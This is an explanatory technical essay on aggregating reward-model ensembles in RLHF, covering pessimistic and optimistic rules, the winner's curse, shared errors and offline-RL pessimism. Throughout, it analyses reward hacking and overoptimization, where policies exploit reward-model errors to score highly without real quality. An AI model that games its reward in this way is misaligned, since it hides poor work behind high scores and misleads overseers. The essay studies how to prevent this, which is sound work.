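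The exact formula has none of these problems and takes no more work to compute. With few models, however, it is statistically biased, because on average it is less pessimistic than it would be with the full distribution. For lopsided cases like B, that bias seems a smaller fault than penalizing a response because one model scored it highly.

### Is optimism the Bayesian answer?

Hahami and colleagues describe the optimistic formula as the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model, provided that one accepts the success probability exp(r/β) and has no concern for robustness. The optimism comes entirely from this assumed success probability, so their description does not imply that a rational agent is optimistic by default, with pessimism as an added precaution.

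Consider a Bayesian who simply wants the highest expected reward. The KL penalty doesn't involve r, and the reward enters the objective linearly, so averaging over p gives

$$\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\mu(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This Bayesian values B at its mean, 1.2. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) similarly observe in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot unsure of its reward function ignores that uncertainty if it plans for the expected reward.

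The optimistic formula averages exp(r/β) instead of r, so high scores have a disproportionate effect on the result. The result indicates which response was probably chosen, given that the outcome was a success. That doesn't make the response a good choice, just as the overrepresentation of lottery winners among people who became rich overnight is no reason to buy a ticket.

Researchers in control as inference had already met this problem in settings where an action's consequences are partly random. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), a tutorial, explains that the method then favours risky actions because it implicitly assumes that the agent can influence the random outcomes, subject to a penalty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the effect to the same inequality that puts the optimistic value above the mean. The tutorial's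 remedy is to hold the probabilities of the random outcomes fixed, so that the agent optimizes only its own actions and the objective is again an ordinary expectation. For a reward model, the equivalent is to stop the helper from changing p, which gives the mean.

*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) is more critical of the exponentiated reward, treating it as an approximation that does not perform valid Bayesian inference about which action is best and can lead to arbitrarily poor conclusions. In the running example, if each of the five models is equally likely to be right, B has a 20% chance of being the best response, because only model 1 ranks it first, and C has an 80% chance. But the optimistic policy at β = 1 produces B 81% of the time.

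A Bayesian who likes risk could still use the optimistic formula. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, derives the same expression for an agent whose utility grows exponentially with reward. Such an agent would consider B as good as a guaranteed reward of 3.42. Reversing the sign in the exponent produces an agent that dislikes risk and uses the pessimistic formula. Both agents can hold the same beliefs about B and reason correctly from them, so calling one formula Bayesian and the other robust does not really distinguish them.

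O'Donoghue wants the formula to favour risk because this leads an agent to try things it knows little about. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) gives an example with two options, where the formula favours the uncertain one and the agent therefore learns its value. This is a good reason for optimism when feedback follows, but it depends on gaining information, which is not part of the derivation from "success".

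### When the uncertainty has a heavy tail

The average of exp(r/β) can be infinite, depending on how fast the probability of very high rewards falls off. *Economic Networks* (2022), a textbook, calls a distribution light-tailed if the average of exp(tr) is finite for some positive t, and heavy-tailed otherwise. The optimistic formula uses this average at t = 1/β.

The lognormal distribution, which describes a variable whose logarithm is Gaussian, is heavy-tailed, and its standard form has a mean of about 1.65. If a response's uncertain reward follows this standard form, a risk-neutral Bayesian values the response at about 1.65, the pessimistic formula gives a value between 0 and 1.65, and the optimistic formula gives an infinite value at every β. The optimistic policy would then produce only this response, however large the KL penalty.

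A light tail can cause the same problem when β is small. If r follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the optimistic value is 1.39 at β = 2, 2.64 at β = 1.1, and infinite for any β of 1 or less. If the heavy tail is on the low side, the pessimistic value diverges to minus infinity instead, and the policy never produces the response.

This does not show up in an ensemble, because the average of five finite numbers is finite. The estimate always lies within β log K of the highest score. But with a heavy tail, the highest score tends to grow faster than log K as models are added, so the estimate keeps rising instead of converging. The problem does not show up in the Gaussian shortcut either, which gives a finite value of 3.98 for the lognormal at β = 1. When tails are heavy, Hahami and colleagues suggest replacing the exponential average with quantile-based measures, such as the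 average over the worst few percent of outcomes.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a related problem in which the heavy tail is in the scores across responses rather than in the uncertainty about one response. They prove that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays close to zero. Such a policy produces responses that score above a very high threshold t with probability c/t, slightly more often than the reference policy does. The average score rises by roughly c, and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows.

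They also checked two reward models, using 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 generated by a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case among the random strings. A model that reads inputs of limited length also has a highest possible score, so it can't produce a true infinity. This is reassuring about the spread of scores across responses, but it is weaker evidence about how far several models might disagree on a single strange response, which the optimistic formula depends on.

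### One response at a time, or one model throughout

The effective rewards above combine the scores separately for each response, so the min rule can use model 5's score for one response and model 2's for the next. The alternative is to treat each reward model as a complete hypothesis about what people want and choose one model for the whole policy.

An invented example with two models and two prompts shows the difference. Each prompt has a plain answer and a bold one.

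| | Prompt 1, plain | Prompt 1, bold | Prompt 2, plain | Prompt 2, bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 3 |

The min rule scores both bold answers at −1 and picks the plain answer each time, for an average of 0.5. The result changes if a pessimist has to choose one model for the whole policy. Giving the bold answer to both prompts averages 1 under either model, because a low score on one prompt is offset by a high score on the other. The bold policy's worst case is therefore 1, and it is chosen.

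The max rule also picks both bold answers, but it credits them with an average of 3, using model 1 for the first prompt and model 2 for the second. Neither model would give that policy more than 1. An optimist limited to one model would choose model 1, say, and give the bold answer only to the first prompt, for an average of 1.75. For any policy π, the four values come in a fixed order:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\min_i r_i\big] \;\le\; \min_i \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i] \;\le\; \max_i \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max_i r_i\big]$$

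So choosing a whole model is milder than choosing response by response, in both directions.

Best-case choice over whole models has a particularly simple solution. Two maximizations can happen in either order:

$$\max_\pi \max_i \big\{ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \big\} = \max_i \max_\pi \big\{ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \big\}$$

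The right-hand side can be computed by running ordinary RLHF against each of the K models separately and keeping the policy from the run with the highest score after subtracting the KL penalty. With responses A, B and C equally likely under the reference policy and β = 1, the run against model 1 reaches 3.95 and no other run gets above 1.15. The selected policy is therefore the one trained against model 1 alone, which produces B 95% of the time. The other four models affect only whether this policy is selected.

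The worst-case problem doesn't split up this way, because swapping a minimum and a maximum can change the result. Its solution maximizes a weighted average of the models, using the same weights for every response. These weights are the ones that make that maximum as low as possible. In the two-prompt example the weights are equal, and the averaged model gives each bold answer a reward of 1 and each plain answer 0.5.

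Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, apply pessimism to whole reward functions. They keep one reward model's network fixed except for its last layer, work out which settings of that layer are compatible with the preference data, and optimize the policy against the worst of them. They prove that this is less conservative than penalizing each response separately for its uncertainty, and argue that too much pessimism prevents training from finding good policies.

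However, the milder, whole-model version needs a stronger assumption than the min rule. The min rule gives a lower bound on a policy's true reward if, for every response, at least one model does not overrate it, and this can be a different model for each response. The whole-model version needs a single model that does not overrate the policy on average. An ensemble may not contain such a model if its members overrate different responses.

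Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot crossing terrain that its designer hadn't anticipated. They sampled reward functions compatible with the designer's instructions and planned for the worst case, choosing the worst function either separately at each step or once for the whole route. The step-by-step version was substantially more robust. Their explanation is that it can rely on different functions to recognize different dangers, whereas the whole-route version needs one function that recognizes all of them. Five reward models are also a small sample, so they probably can't be relied on to include one that recognizes every danger either.

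### Why the zero point matters

All these calculations assume that the models share a zero point, which Bradley-Terry training does not set. Adding the same constant to every model's scores only raises each effective reward by that constant. But lowering only model 1's scores by five points, the shift that earlier made the min rule pick B, also distorts the effective rewards. The variance of the scores for B, the strange response, drops from 3.62 to 0.02, while the variance for A, the ordinary one, rises from 0.004 to 4.0. At β = 1 the pessimistic formula values B at 0.19 and A at −2.42, so it picks B. A variance penalty fails in the same way as the min rule because the variance between models depends on their zero points.

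Best-case choice over whole models is equally sensitive to a constant added to one model's scores. If model 3's scores are all 100 points higher, the run against model 3 reaches the highest score and is selected, even though it produces the same policy as before.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that "rewards are not absolute, they are relative". The five models' differences for B minus A are 4.0, −0.7, −0.7, −0.7 and −0.9, regardless of each model's zero point. To apply a min or max rule to these, someone has to choose a reference response and set its score to zero in every model.

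The choice of reference response can determine which response a rule picks. With A set to zero, B's lowest score is −0.9, so the min rule keeps A. With B set to zero, A's lowest score is −4.0, so the min rule keeps B. In general, the min rule keeps the reference unless every model scores the alternative higher. The max rule switches if even one model scores the alternative higher, so it picks B when A is the reference and A when B is. The min rule is therefore cautious about leaving whichever response is set to zero.

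Researchers have chosen several defaults. The term that Eisenstein and colleagues add to the training loss roughly makes a typical training response the reference. Zhang and colleagues subtract the same reward function's average score for a set of acceptable answers. Any constant then cancels, and the policy only has to look better than those answers. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, train an ensemble of policies directly on preferences and treat log(π_ℓ/π_ref), multiplied by β, as the reward implied by policy ℓ. Before taking the minimum, they subtract the average implied reward of other recorded responses to the same prompt. The final policy has a closed form:

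$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y \mid x) \propto \min_\ell\; \pi_\ell(y \mid x)\, e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}$$

where ζ_ℓ(x) is the average they subtract, divided by β. A response stays likely only if every member of the ensemble, after this correction, gives it a reasonable probability.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points in their simulations: the robot's starting position, the average behaviour in the training environment, and a benchmark computed from all possible routes. The training average worked best. They attribute this to the similarity between the test and training terrain, which meant that familiar behaviour was usually still available and safe. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

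## Why does choosing the top score favour errors, and which errors can an ensemble reveal?

An unbiased reward model, whose errors average to zero across all responses, can still overrate the response it ranks first. A response ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the model scores it too high, so choosing the top score also selects for overestimates. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the item's value most.

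Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the same effect in decisions of all kinds. In their simplest example (quoted in the online reference entry *Optimizer's curse*), three options are all worth zero, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and believes its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, apply the idea to best-of-n. The more responses a system samples, the more likely it is to return one that the reward model badly overrates.

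### A hundred equally good responses

Suppose a policy produces 100 responses, each with a true reward of zero. Five reward models score every response, with independent Gaussian errors of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because the true rewards are all zero, the top-scoring response's score is entirely overestimation.

| Rule | Average score of all 100 | Average score of the winner | Winner's lead over the average |
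|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Mean | 0 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Min | −1.16 | 0.36 | 1.52 |
| Max | 1.16 | 3.04 | 1.87 |

The mean rule overstates less than a single model because the average of five independent errors has a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 1 for a single error. The max rule in effect picks the largest of 500 errors. Under the min rule, a response gets a high score only if all five errors are fairly high, which is rare.

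The min rule has the smallest overstatement of the four, 0.36, because it lowers the scores of all 100 responses by roughly the same amount. That amount is about 1.16, since the lowest of five errors averages −1.16. Subtracting 2.51 from all of a single model's scores would bring its overstatement to zero without changing which response wins. Such a shift matters only if the system compares the score with something outside the ranking, such as a fixed threshold for declining to answer.

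The last column of the table leaves out the constant, and the mean rule has the smallest figure there. That figure reflects noise, which does harm once responses differ in quality. If two responses have true rewards one point apart, a single model ranks the better one first 76% of the time, the mean rule 94%, and the min and max rules 86% each. Min and max tie because Gaussian errors are symmetric, so a high error is as likely as an equally low one. With errors of this kind, the mean is the most accurate way to combine the five scores, and both pessimism and optimism reduce accuracy without any benefit.

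### When the models are surer of some responses than others

The min and max rules favour particular kinds of response only when uncertainty differs between responses. If the five errors on a response have a standard deviation of s, the min rule lowers its score by 1.16s on average, and the max rule raises it by the same amount.

In the running example, the models nearly agree about A, the ordinary response, but disagree about B, the unusual one. As a result, B's lead of 0.2 under the mean rule becomes a deficit of 0.8 under the min rule and a lead of 3.9 under the max rule. If B's five scores had been as close together as A's, B would have led by 0.2 under all three rules.

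The mean rule also favours responses with uncertain scores. Suppose 90 of the 100 equally good responses are ordinary, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, and ten are strange, with a standard deviation of 1. Nearly all the largest errors will be on strange responses, so the mean rule picks a strange one about 99% of the time and the max rule virtually always does. The min rule picks one about a quarter of the time, still more than their 10% share of the pool. A developer who searches many responses for the highest average score therefore gets a policy that leans towards unfamiliar responses.

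Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposes four rewrites and tries them on a small set of test questions. The best one replaces the current instructions if it scores higher. By the end, the score on those questions exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. These errors come from small test sets rather than a reward model, but both cases involve choosing the top score. One remedy is to correct the scores directly for the effect of selection.

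Hu and Tang estimate what fraction of the spread among candidates reflects real differences, then multiply the winner's lead over the average candidate by that fraction. With 16 questions, the winners' average lead was within 0.6 points of their true average lead after this correction, and 5.0 points away without it.

Shrinkage can change the winner only when some candidates are more uncertain than others. Suppose that responses to this prompt usually have a true reward of about 0, give or take 1. B's five scores are scattered, so their average has a standard error of about 0.95, and shrinkage moves it from 1.2 to about 0.63. A's average is precise and stays at 1.0, so A wins. A Bayesian who treats the five scores as a complete list of B's possible rewards would still value B at 1.2, but one who also knows what responses are usually worth has reason to value it lower.

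This correction, shrinkage, pulls uncertain scores towards the typical value, so unlike a pessimistic rule it can raise a score as well as lower it. If responses to the prompt were usually worth about 3, the same calculation would raise B to about 2.1 and leave A at 1.0. Shrinkage often looks like pessimism at the top of the ranking because the scores there are above typical, so it lowers them.

### When more search lowers the true reward

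The winner's curse doesn't by itself make responses worse. Suppose the true rewards of the responses also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, and a single model scores them with errors that have the same standard deviation. The top-scoring response then has an average true reward of 1.09 when chosen from ten responses and 1.77 when chosen from 100. In both cases its average score is twice its average true reward, but choosing from more responses still gives a better one on average.

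Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n, the expected true reward changes direction at most once as the search gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Reward hacking, in which the true reward stagnates or falls, usually appears as a rise followed by a fall. This pattern occurs when the highest-scoring responses are worse than those scoring slightly lower, so the errors must depend on some feature of the responses instead of being random.

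*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example of such an error that passes the usual checks. An analyst fits a straight line to data from randomly assigned treatments and uses it to choose a treatment. The model is accurate, stable and calibrated, and the analyst keeps separate data for evaluation. Yet the recommended treatment has a large predicted benefit and no real benefit, because it lies where data are sparse.

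### Errors that averaging removes and errors it keeps

Whether five models help against this depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab split the score that model j gives to a response y into

$$r_j(y) = q(y) + b_j + c(y) + u_j(y)$$

where q is the true reward, b_j is a constant for the prompt, c is the error that all the models share on that response, and u_j is the error specific to model j. Averaging shrinks the model-specific errors and leaves c untouched. Disagreement between models has the opposite blind spot. It comes from the model-specific errors (and from the constants, if they differ between models), and c has no effect on it.

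If each model's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the error of the average has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho\right)$$

For five models with unit variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, compared with 0.2 for five independent models. Dividing σ² by the variance of the average gives the effective number of models, K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ), which is the number of independent models whose average would have the same variance. Here it is 5/3, or about 1.7.

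The table applies this to 100 equally good responses, using the mean rule. Disagreement is the expected variance of the five scores around their own average, assuming the constants are equal.

| Correlation | Error variance of the mean | Disagreement | Effective number of models | Winner's overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 | 2.41 |

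Further down the table, the models agree more but their average gets worse, so an engineer who looked only at disagreement would trust the wrong ensemble. Adding models doesn't help much. At a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of models can never exceed 2, and even unlimited models would only reduce the overstatement from 1.94 to 1.77.

Afrin and Shihab turn the variance into a limit on what search can exploit. They assume that errors are no more prone to extremes than Gaussian ones. If v is the variance of the average error, the expected overstatement of the best of n responses is at most

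$$\sqrt{2\,v\,\log n}$$

plus the average of the constants b_j. With v = 0.6, the bound is 2.35 for 100 responses and 3.32 for 10,000, so it grows slowly. It is also somewhat loose, since the exact figure for 100 equally good responses is 1.94. Hu and Tang similarly warn that √(2 log n) approximates the largest of n standard Gaussian errors well only when n is large.

The expected regret, meaning the true reward lost relative to the best response in the sample, is at most twice this. The winner's total score is at least as high as that of the truly best response, so if its true reward is lower by some amount, its error must exceed the best response's error by at least that amount. The difference between these two errors cannot exceed the range from the lowest error to the highest. The constants b_j cancel because they are the same for both responses.

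These bounds suit best-of-n, where all responses come from one fixed policy. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy, and Afrin and Shihab warn that the policy can move to responses where the assumption about errors no longer holds. Slow growth in log n therefore does not guarantee that a long training run will exploit errors slowly.

### How much error real models share

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how well nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Each item had 100 human annotations, and a model was counted as wrong when it disagreed with most of the annotators. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent models. By the same calculation, any number of similar models would be worth at most about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items,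 whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the majority view may be debatable for some of these shared errors. But a test on pairs of responses, which is closer to what reward models do, also gave an effective number of 2.0.

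Afrin and Shihab found an even lower number for reward models. Four models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. With 32 candidate responses per prompt, using all four instead of one cut the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model's responses and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another's. The choice of responses improved less, with regret falling from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

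In a second audit, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems, and five reward models scored them. For 44 of the problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct. The best single reward model, which Afrin and Shihab chose on separate data, picked a correct answer for nine problems. The mean rule did so for 12, and the min rule and a penalty for disagreement for 13 each. A difference of one problem in 120 is no evidence that pessimism beats averaging, and the ensembles' advantage over the best single model is also within the margin of error. In a more sensitive comparison across all possible subsets of the reward models, five models beat one by 2.8 percentage points. Afrin and Shihab did not test a max rule.

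Even the errors that an ensemble could in principle reveal may not show up clearly as disagreement among its members. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles to compare summaries, starting every member from the same pretrained model. They took their labels from another reward model, trained on the full set of human comparisons, and treated those labels as the truth so that they could measure error exactly. They then checked whether the members disagreed most where the ensemble was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, and the latter explains about 13% of the variation in error.

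Even a perfect measure of uncertainty would not reach a correlation of 1, because an uncertain guess is sometimes right by luck. But the test understates shared error, because it can't count mistakes that the model supplying the labels also makes. Gleave and Irving also used disagreement to choose 4,096 training comparisons, and the resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on a random selection.

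They suspect that the cause is the shared pretrained model, which leaves the members too similar. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted even in ensembles where Eisenstein and colleagues varied the pretraining seed. Switching to another way of measuring uncertainty is not a simple fix, since *RewardUQ* finds that the best method depends on the case.

### What more models can and cannot fix

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) considers a policy that maximizes the average of K reward models minus a KL penalty. As K grows, the policy's expected true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the true reward itself. The paper's bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so using four times as many models halves the bound.

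The proof assumes that the scores are bounded, that the models are independent draws from the same training process, and that the errors on each response average to zero across possible training runs. The last assumption rules out shared error, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work. The theorem therefore explains why averaging removes errors specific to individual training runs, but it doesn't apply to a mistake that every run makes.

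The score for response C, the padded answer, is such a mistake. Its true reward is 0, but all five models score it at about 1.5. If the training data lead every run to overrate padding by that much, the average of 5,000 models will also be about 1.5.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no other way of combining the scores would expose C. Let h be any function that assigns a number to each response. If we add h to the true reward and subtract it from every model's error, the scores don't change, because each is the sum of the two. The disagreement between models doesn't change either. A shared error and a real difference in quality therefore produce identical data.

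Two different situations can therefore produce the same ten scores for A and C. In the first, C is worth 0 and the models share an error of 1.5. In the second, C is worth 1.5 and the models are right. A is worth 1 in both, so A is the better choice in the first situation and C in the second. Any rule that uses only the scores must make the same choice in both situations, so it will be wrong in one of them. The min, mean and max rules all pick C, which is wrong in the first.

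### Checking from outside

To tell the two situations apart, developers need evidence from outside the ensemble or a justified assumption about what shared errors look like. Another reward model is the easiest such evidence to get, but it makes errors too. When an auditor compares the five models against it, each of its mistakes appears in all five comparisons and looks exactly like an error the ensemble shares. Afrin and Shihab used a single outside reward model for that audit, so their estimate of 1.5 effective models may be too low.

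An outside judge's own errors can inflate the estimate of an ensemble's error variance. Using two judges solves this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. The auditor computes the ensemble's errors against each judge separately and keeps only the variation that the two sets share. In a simulation where the true error variance was 0.625, the estimate was 1.63 with one very noisy judge and 0.62 with two.

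Independent judges are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside reward models from different families and found that the models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The models agreed less on the open-ended prompts, where responses cannot be checked against an answer key as maths answers can, though people can still judge them.

Reviewers need to read some high-scoring responses on which the models agree, as well as responses on which they disagree. If a developer sends them only the disputed responses, they will read B but not C. If 5% of the high-scoring responses on which the models agree contain a flaw like C's, and reviewers can recognize it, reading 60 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

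## Is pessimism the right rule when no more feedback will come?

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset, so the policy can't try out actions before deployment. Researchers study it for cases where experiments are expensive or dangerous. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) cites electronic health records and logs of human driving as example datasets. RLHF often works the same way. After training the reward models, developers optimize the policy against the models' scores, and no one judges the new responses.

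The main difficulty is coverage, meaning how well the available data represent the responses that a policy would produce. Suppose a dataset has 100 noisy ratings of a good response worth 1 and one rating for each of 20 bad responses worth 0. If each rating has a standard deviation of 1, the good response's average is accurate to about 0.1, but the highest of the 20 single ratings averages 1.87. A neutral rule, which picks the highest estimate without adjusting for uncertainty, therefore picks a bad response about 96% of the time. Jin and colleagues call this form of the winner's curse spurious correlation. A few more ratings of the chosen response would expose the mistake, but they can't be collected offline.

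### Why a lower bound limits the loss

A lower confidence bound is an estimate minus a margin that grows with its uncertainty, and an upper confidence bound is the estimate plus that margin. Write μᵢ for the true reward of option i, μ̂ᵢ for its estimate and bᵢ for its margin. Suppose the margins are wide enough that every true reward lies within bᵢ of its estimate. Let p be the option with the highest lower bound, and let g be any other option. Then

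$$\mu_p \;\ge\; \hat\mu_p - b_p \;\ge\; \hat\mu_g - b_g \;\ge\; \mu_g - 2b_g$$

The outer steps hold because the margins are wide enough, and the middle step holds because p has the highest lower bound. So the pessimist's choice is worse than g by at most twice g's margin. This bound doesn't depend on the margins of the other options, however wide they are. Since g could be any option, the pessimist does nearly as well as the best of the options with narrow margins.

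For the optimist, let o be the option with the highest upper bound, and mark the truly best option with a star:

$$\mu_o \;\ge\; (\hat\mu_o + b_o) - 2b_o \;\ge\; (\hat\mu_* + b_*) - 2b_o \;\ge\; \mu_* - 2b_o$$

Under an optimistic rule, the possible loss depends on the error margin of the option picked, and the rule favours options with wide margins. The loss can therefore reach twice the margin of the option the data covers worst. If feedback followed, trying that option would narrow its margin, but with a fixed dataset the margin does not change.

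In the example with 21 responses and a margin of three standard errors, the pessimistic rule picks a bad response well under 1% of the time, while the optimistic rule virtually always picks one.

In the running example, suppose the ordinary response A has an estimate of 1.0 with a margin of 0.1, and the unusual response B has an estimate of 1.2 with a margin of 3. The lower bounds are 0.9 and −1.8, so the pessimistic rule picks A. If B is actually worth 4, this choice loses about 3 points, which is consistent with the guarantee because it only ensures a result within 6 points of B. Pessimism protects a developer from doing much worse than the well-covered options, but it gives almost no protection against missing something better that the data barely cover.

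### What the data have to cover

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a more general version that holds for any score f̂ standing in for a true objective f. If x* is the best option and x̂ is the one with the highest score, then

$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \;\le\; \min_x \Big\{ [f(x^*) - f(x)] + [f(x) - \hat f(x)] \Big\} + \max_x \big[\hat f(x) - f(x)\big]$$

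The minimum is small if there is at least one good option that the score doesn't underrate by much. The maximum is the largest overestimate anywhere, so one large overestimate can make the result bad. This asymmetry is the argument for pessimism, which accepts more underestimates in exchange for fewer overestimates.

When the options are whole policies, the guarantee for a neutral rule requires all-policy coverage, meaning data that are informative about every candidate policy. The guarantee for a pessimistic rule requires only single-policy coverage, meaning data informative about one good policy. A common measure of coverage is the largest ratio between how often a policy produces a response and how often that response occurs in the data. If a response makes up 20% of a policy's output and 2% of the data, its ratio is 10. All-policy coverage requires the largest ratio to be moderate for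 every candidate policy, even one that produces only gibberish.

Buckman and colleagues admit that a neutral rule won't always do as badly as its worst case, but they expect it to come close on most real tasks. Bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and the data contain little information about most of them. A neutral rule will probably overrate some of these policies and select one, which is likely to be bad. This argument about typical problems isn't a theorem, but it seems right for text, since almost every possible string of words is a bad answer to a given question.

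Buckman and colleagues also study partial pessimism, where a number α between 0 and 1 scales the penalty. The bound on the loss then contains (1 + α) times the uncertainty of a good policy and (1 − α) times the uncertainty of the least certain one. If those uncertainties are 0.1 and 3, and the good policy is the best one, the bound falls from 3.1 at α = 0 to 0.2 at α = 1. Full pessimism always gives the lowest bound, but it can still be too cautious for a particular problem, and they write that the best α generally lies between 0 and 1.

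Jin and colleagues extend the theory to tasks with many steps, where an error at one step affects the estimates for earlier ones. Their method subtracts a penalty Γₕ from the estimated value of each action at step h. The penalty is the bonus that online methods use to encourage exploration, with its sign switched. If the penalties are large enough to cover the estimation errors, the loss is at most

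$$2 \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h, a_h)\big]$$

where H is the number of steps, sₕ and aₕ are the situation and action at step h, and the average is over the situations and actions that the best policy π* would encounter. Data about the best policy's own path are therefore sufficient. For problems where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues prove that no method can have a much better worst-case guarantee, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

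### Pessimism with comparisons

Annotators in RLHF usually compare responses instead of rating them. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, adapt the theory to this case. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features φ, such as the numbers that a pretrained language model computes just before its output layer. Their method collects all the weights that are reasonably compatible with the comparisons and judges each policy by the worst of them. This is pessimism over whole reward functions, and it gives a policy the value

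$$\hat J(\pi) = \big(\bar\phi_\pi - v\big)^{\top}\hat\theta \;-\; c\,\Big\|(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1/2}\big(\bar\phi_\pi - v\big)\Big\|$$

where φ̄_π is the policy's average feature vector, θ̂ is the best estimate of the weights, v is a reference vector, and Σ summarizes the feature differences in the recorded comparisons. The constant c sets the width of the confidence region, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. The penalty is large when a policy differs from the reference in a direction that the comparisons hardly explored.

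The reference vector is needed for the same reason that min and max rules need a common zero point. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), and annotators compare only these two. Their comparisons can be used to estimate the weight on the second feature but not the first. Without a reference, the penalty for either response grows without limit as λ shrinks, even though the data can show which response is better. With one response as the reference, the first feature cancels and the other response's penalty is moderate. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

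With this penalty, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, if the data cover the best policy relative to the reference. Zhu and colleagues also construct a four-action problem in which the neutral rule has an expected loss of at least 0.1 at every sample size above one, while the pessimistic rule's loss shrinks towards zero.

More data help the neutral rule only if they concern the right responses. Suppose annotators compare A with C a million times and A with B once. If B is one point worse than A, the annotator still prefers B in that single comparison 27% of the time, and a neutral rule then picks B. Its expected loss from this mistake is 0.27 points, and another million comparisons of A with C won't reduce it. A pessimistic rule with A as the reference keeps A, because one comparison isn't enough to show that B is better.

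### Is the KL penalty already pessimistic enough?

The KL penalty in RLHF already discourages the policy from moving away from the reference policy. Buckman and colleagues show that a similar penalty, on departures from the policy that produced the data, amounts to an uncertainty penalty with a very crude measure of uncertainty. The penalty treats all departures alike and doesn't weaken as data accumulate, so methods that use it may never find the best policy, even with infinite data.

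If the developer really wants the policy to stay close to the reference, though, the KL penalty is part of the goal. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that a neutral rule can then do without extra pessimism. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula for the best policy implies

$$e^{-1/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; e^{1/\beta}$$

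for every policy that could turn out to be optimal. No such policy can concentrate on a response that the reference policy almost never produces, so data that cover the reference policy also cover all the candidates to some extent. The number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the optimum grows like 1/ε, the same rate as for pessimistic methods. Without a KL penalty, it grows like 1/ε². In simulations, Wu and colleagues found that the neutral rule performed about as well as the more complicated methods.

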